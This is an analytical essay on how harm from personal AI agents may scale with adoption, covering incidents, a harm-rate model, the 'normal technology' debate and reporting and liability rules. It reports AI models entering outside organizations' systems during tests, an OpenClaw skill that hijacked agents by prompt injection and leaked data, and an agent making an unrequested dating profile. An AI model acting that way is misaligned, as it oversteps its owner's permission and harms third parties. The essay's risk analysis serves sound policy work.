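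Anthropic considers such behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and the released models have extra safeguards. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often a household's agent will misbehave. But the organizations whose systems the models entered hadn't chosen to take part in a test, and slow consumer adoption didn't protect them.

Anthropic also took until August to notice one of the incidents, which happened in January. Its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the incident. A wider search of 481 million transcripts then found no other case as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident in which the UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given a model internet access for a test, so better-sealed test environments would not prevent every case.

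### OpenClaw and harm before mass use

OpenClaw shows that exposure risks can appear before many people have tried agents. In March, the Ipsos survey found that only about 4.5% of US adults had ever tried an agent of any kind. OpenClaw had already had several kinds of problems by then.

The first involved skills, the add-ons that tell OpenClaw how to do particular tasks. Anyone could write and share one. In January, two months after the software's first release, Cisco's AI security researchers tested a skill written by a third party. They found that, without the user noticing, it sent data to outsiders and carried out prompt injection, which means hijacking an agent with instructions hidden in the text it reads. They also found that the skill repository did too little to keep out malicious submissions.

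OpenClaw's owners could also expose their own data by accident. The agent needs broad access to be useful, so strangers who can reach a misconfigured copy may get the owner's email, calendar and messages. A few days after Cisco's test, reporters revealed that an exposed database at Moltbook, the social network for agents, let anyone take control of any agent on the site.

In February Jack Luo, a computer science student, said that his OpenClaw agent had created a profile for him on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site where agents act for people, and had begun screening possible matches. Luo had set up the agent to explore what it could do and connect to platforms for agents. He had not explicitly asked for a dating profile, and he said this one was not an authentic picture of him. The agent may not have broken any instruction, since "explore" could cover almost anything. AFP also found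 a MoltMatch profile that used a Malaysian model's photos without her consent, so agents can harm even people who have never used one.

In March, less than four months after OpenClaw's first release, China restricted its use in institutions. The authorities' concerns included leaks and unauthorized deletion of data. Households remained free to use it, but the restrictions show that a government can act long before a product reaches most homes.

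These cases are good evidence that harm can come early, but weak evidence of how common it is, because Cisco tested only one skill and Luo is one person. Nobody knows how many people were running OpenClaw, so even a full count of victims would not be enough to calculate the rate of harm.

OpenClaw 2.0 was easier to install, but it stored passwords unencrypted, and its sandbox, which isolates untrusted code, was off by default. Less experienced people could therefore start using OpenClaw before its default settings were safe for them.

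### Agents times actions times chance of harm

A simple sum shows how exposure risks grow. If N agents each take *a* consequential actions a week, and each action has a chance *h* of causing harm, the expected number of harmful actions a week is

N × a × h.

A consequential action here is one that changes something outside the agent, such as sending a message, paying a bill or deleting a file. The table assumes one agent per everyday user. The shares of adults for late 2028 come from the forecast in the previous section, but the figures for actions and harm are invented.

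| Case | Agents | Actions per agent per week | Chance of harm per action | Harmful actions per week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 (2% of adults) | 5 million | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 100 |
| Late 2028, skeptic (3.5%) | 9 million | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 180 |
| Late 2028, central (7%) | 19 million | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 380 |
| Late 2028, optimist (10%) | 27 million | 20 | 1 in 1 million | 540 |
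| Central, agents do more | 19 million | 100 | 1 in 1 million | 1,900 |
| Central, agents are safer | 19 million | 20 | 1 in 10 million | 38 |

The skeptic's and the optimist's estimates of the number of agents differ by a factor of three. What agents do and how safely they do it could each plausibly change by more than that, so a better adoption forecast would remove only part of the uncertainty about harm. Agents that people use less often, or have forgotten to disconnect, would add to every row.

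Stein found that tools for taking action, as opposed to reading or analyzing, grew from 27% to 65% of agent tool use between November 2024 and February 2026. Most of that use was in software development, so the trend in households could be different. The shift matters for security in any setting, because a hijacked agent can send money to a thief only if it has tools for taking action.

If the share of adults with a personal agent grows from 2% in mid-2026 to 7% in late 2028, that is growth of about 70% a year, and the number of agents doubles every 16 months. Halving the chance of harm per action would therefore delay any given level of harm by 16 months, and cutting it to a tenth would delay it by more than four years.

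#### What a default setting can do

If the number of agents keeps growing by 70% a year and nothing else changes, harmful actions will pass 500 a week in about July 2029. A single phone maker could bring that date forward by almost two years. Suppose that in September 2027 it switches on an agent by default on 80 million American phones, and that each agent takes only four consequential actions a week, such as answering a message or accepting a new delivery time. These agents would add 320 harmful actions a week to the 190 from other agents, so the total would pass 500 immediately, 22 months early.

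Much depends on how the default works. If the phone asked before each action, and owners caught nine in ten of the harmful ones, the default would add only 32 harmful actions a week. The total would then pass 500 about six weeks early.

Such a default might hardly affect the main question, which counts only tasks that people asked for. A forecaster could correctly predict that agents would not become an everyday habit and still underestimate the harm they did.

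#### What the sum leaves out

The sum gives an average, but the harm may not be spread evenly over time. Stein points out that many agents run on the same few models, so one faulty update could make them all fail together. An average of 100 harmful actions a week could mean 100 every week, or none for a year and then 5,200 in one afternoon. Banks and stores could probably handle a steady 100 a week much more easily.

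The chance of harm also depends on how many agents there are. Criminals have little reason to hide malicious instructions on a web page if almost none of its visitors have an agent. If attackers' efforts grew in proportion to the number of agents, 3.5 times as many agents would mean about 12 times as much harm. Better defenses could cancel out this increase, but nobody yet has the data to tell which effect is larger.

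Some harms are too small for anyone to report. In *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 17 AI models choose between pairs of similar products in a simulated online store, in more than 80,000 trials. They varied the products' prices, ratings and order, and added nudges such as a "best seller" label. Nudges shifted the choices of 30 human participants by about 10 percentage points. The effects on agents, across all these cues, reached more than 90 points.

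Part of that sensitivity is reasonable, since an agent with no other instructions should usually pick the cheaper of two similar products. Following a label that any seller can add is harder to defend. Each buyer would lose very little because the products were similar, but the total loss would grow as people delegate more purchases. Newer models may be harder to sway than those of 2025.

### Crowds and habits

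Crowd risks depend on how many agents use the same service at once, so they can arise even if only a small share of the country's people have agents. In a city of a million adults where 7% have an agent, 3,500 agents would call a clinic if 5% of them phoned when appointments opened at eight o'clock. If the clinic's phone line could take only 2,000 calls an hour, patients phoning for themselves wouldn't get through. Stein describes similar possibilities for government websites and emergency lines, as well as an "agent bank run" in which many agents withdraw money at once, but notes that such risks are still mostly theoretical.

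The adoption forecast matters most for risks that come from habit. People won't forget how to dispute a bill because an agent did it once, but they might after five years of leaving it to an agent, especially if the company's procedure changed in the meantime. Dependence on a provider also builds up slowly, along with the agent's memory of its owner. If most people stop using agents within months, neither problem will become widespread.

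Even habit risks depend on how much of a particular task people delegate and for how many years, not on whether they use an agent three days a week. Someone who hands every insurance claim to an agent may lose that skill even if they use the agent only once a month. The question about weekly use, with about an even chance of Yes, is therefore a better guide to habit risks than the main question. Either way, large effects before 2030 seem unlikely because few people will have delegated anything for long enough.

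### Whether slow adoption gives society time

The best-known case that society will have time to adapt is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. It separates the invention of better AI methods from the development of products, the decision to use them, and their spread through society. Different factors limit the speed of each stage. A new model can appear overnight, but people still have to change their habits, and organizations have to change how they work.

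Narayanan and Kapoor support this with the example of electricity, which took decades to benefit factories because they first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. In August 2024, about 40% of US adults used generative AI, but it assisted only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. They also describe a gap between what agents can do and what they can do reliably. Even in booking travel, mistakes are costly enough that companies can't let an agent learn by trial and error on customers.

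The central claim of AI as Normal Technology, as its newsletter put it in September 2025, is that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI, not when companies develop it. If so, governments and companies can intervene at many points between the development of a new model and its effects. For example, after the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in share prices to which automated trading may have contributed, regulators introduced curbs such as circuit breakers, which pause trading.

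The forecast for agents broadly fits this argument, since a central estimate of 7% of adults by late 2028 leaves time to learn from early mistakes. But the essay concedes that regulation is slow and that regulators could intervene too late if adoption is very rapid.

#### The replies

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* objects that Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, such as hospitals buying software, when the most aggressive ones set the pace of adoption. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without going through their institutions. It also argues that AI companies, governments and the military matter far more than ordinary users. The point about aggressive adopters is persuasive for personal agents. People don't need an institution's approval to use an agent at home, and OpenClaw's first users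 gave it access to their email within weeks of its release.

Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised a related objection in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Narayanan. She was less interested in when the last cautious profession would adopt AI than in where the first serious harm would occur, particularly from illegal uses that rules and customers' preferences don't slow down. Narayanan replied that dangers such as pandemics are already serious without AI, and that governments should concentrate on other obstacles to an attack, such as screening orders for the necessary materials.

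Narayanan and Kapoor have since made clear that they don't rely on slow adoption to prevent misuse. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) accepted their view of jobs but not of safety. Kapoor and Narayanan replied that month, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, that an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of organizational adoption. Their case for managing misuse depends instead on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, and on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it.

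Both sides agree that slow adoption offers little protection against risks that require only a few users. It offers more protection against risks that arise from habitual use, because those risks can't develop faster than the habits do.

The timing of exposure risks is harder to forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that software's effects depend on how much people use it, not on whether it is available, and that use grows slowly because people have to change their routines. That is right for a chatbot, which does nothing until someone types. It is less convincing for an agent switched on by default, which can send messages from the first day without any change in its owner's routines. Slow adoption therefore protects owners well only while they have to choose to start an agent and grant it access.

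In April 2025 Cotra also asked Narayanan about a general-purpose personal assistant, available in 2025 or 2026, that could send emails and book flights well enough for him to want to use it. He said that would "definitely be a big shift", enough to change his mind. Dots and Muse are clearly attempts at such an assistant, but agents don't yet meet that standard for flights. If they met it in 2027, that would still be a reason to expect less time to adapt.

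*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, reported that none of its five writers, who came from both camps, would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris at the end of 2029. The three from the AI 2027 side have since shortened their forecasts considerably, so they might no longer say so. All five also wanted companies to tell the public quickly about safety incidents, which would be useful under either view.

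### How harm and adoption affect each other

The sum above counts the harm that adoption causes, but harm can also reduce adoption. A widely reported theft could make people disconnect their agents. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites nuclear power, which a backlash over safety in many countries is widely thought to have severely limited. In the invented figures above, a scandal that halved the number of agents would also halve the harm. If growth then resumed at 70% a year, both would recover in about 16 months.

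People can react only to harm that they notice. The same essay contrasts car crashes, which investigators can usually trace to a product, with the effects of social media, which researchers still dispute. A payment to a thief is relatively easy to trace, as a crash is. If an agent keeps choosing slightly worse headphones because of a label, the harm is harder to establish, and probably nobody would stop using the agent because of it. Public reaction may therefore limit dramatic harms while small ones keep growing.

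Adoption can also raise the average risk per agent, because later users tend to know less about the technology. Suppose each action taken for the 5 million users of mid-2026 has a one in a million chance of causing harm. Another 14 million people join by late 2028, and their chance is three times as high because they grant access more freely and check less. If each user's agent takes 20 actions a week, the early users would suffer 100 harmful actions a week and the newcomers 840. Harmful actions would have risen 9.4-fold, while the number of agents rose only 3.8-fold.

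However, later users may also get safer products. OpenClaw's first users had to manage their own security, while ChatGPT's standard permission menu has no option to skip approval everywhere. The newcomers' threefold risk could disappear if companies chose cautious defaults, but OpenClaw 2.0 shows that a product can become easier to use before it becomes safer. A forecaster could check whether later users are safer by comparing reported losses per user for early and late users.

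### When safeguards, liability rules and reporting are needed

Different adoption paths call for different timetables. The dates below are judgments.

| Adoption path | Safeguards | Liability rules | Incident reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most people give agents up by 2028 | Sealed test environments now, and automatic expiry of access that former users left open | Courts can mostly apply existing law | Now, mainly from developers |
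| Agents become a weekly tool | Vetted add-ons and approval for payments by 2027 | In force by late 2028 | Small losses as well, from 2027 |
| Agents become an everyday habit by late 2028 | The same, plus limits on automated calls and a way to move an agent's memory to another provider | In force by early 2028 | Small losses as well, from 2027 |
| A phone maker switches an agent on by default | Before the switch | Before the switch | From the first day |

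Incident reporting is the first priority whichever path adoption takes. Risks that arise even with few users are already present, and without reports nobody can estimate the chance of harm per action, which is the least certain number in the risk calculation. Companies would also have to report how many actions their agents take, because the rate of harm can't be calculated from the number of incidents alone.

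The European Union has begun to require reports of serious AI incidents, but its rules would probably not cover many of the problems personal agents might cause. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes reporting as an early warning system for high-risk AI systems, a category that may not include an ordinary booking agent. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), serious incidents include death, serious harm to health or property, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental-rights law. One owner's loss of $300 would be unlikely to qualify. If 10,000 owners each lost $300 to the same trick, they would lose $3 million in total, but perhaps none of the cases would have to be reported.

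Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay", as act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that this duty has important limitations and that regulators should interpret it in light of its purpose, so that incidents don't go unreported. It also warns that US state laws may be poorly suited to such incidents. A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, as was the case at Anthropic for seven months, so the rules should also require companies to search their records.

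Liability rules can wait a little longer, but not until agents are widely used. When an agent pays the wrong person, the loss could fall on the owner, the agent's developer, the writer of an add-on or the bank. After the dating-profile case, commentators noted how hard it is to say who is responsible when an agent goes beyond what its owner intended. In the early decades of the car, few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety. If owners of agents similarly bear every loss, developers will have less reason to make agents safer.

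If a liability law takes two years from first draft to enforcement and has to be in force by early 2028, drafting should have begun in early 2026. For the law to be in force when a default is switched on in September 2027, drafting should have begun in September 2025, before OpenClaw existed. But rules written that early might have been designed for the wrong product. Kapoor and Narayanan also object to restricting companies because of harms that may never happen, especially when less restrictive measures are available.

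Lawmakers could avoid some of this problem by tying rules to events instead of dates. A law could require insurance, approval before payments and regular incident reports from any company whose agents can spend money or send messages for more than, say, five million people. These requirements would not apply if agents fell out of use, but a phone maker planning to switch on 80 million of them would have to comply first.
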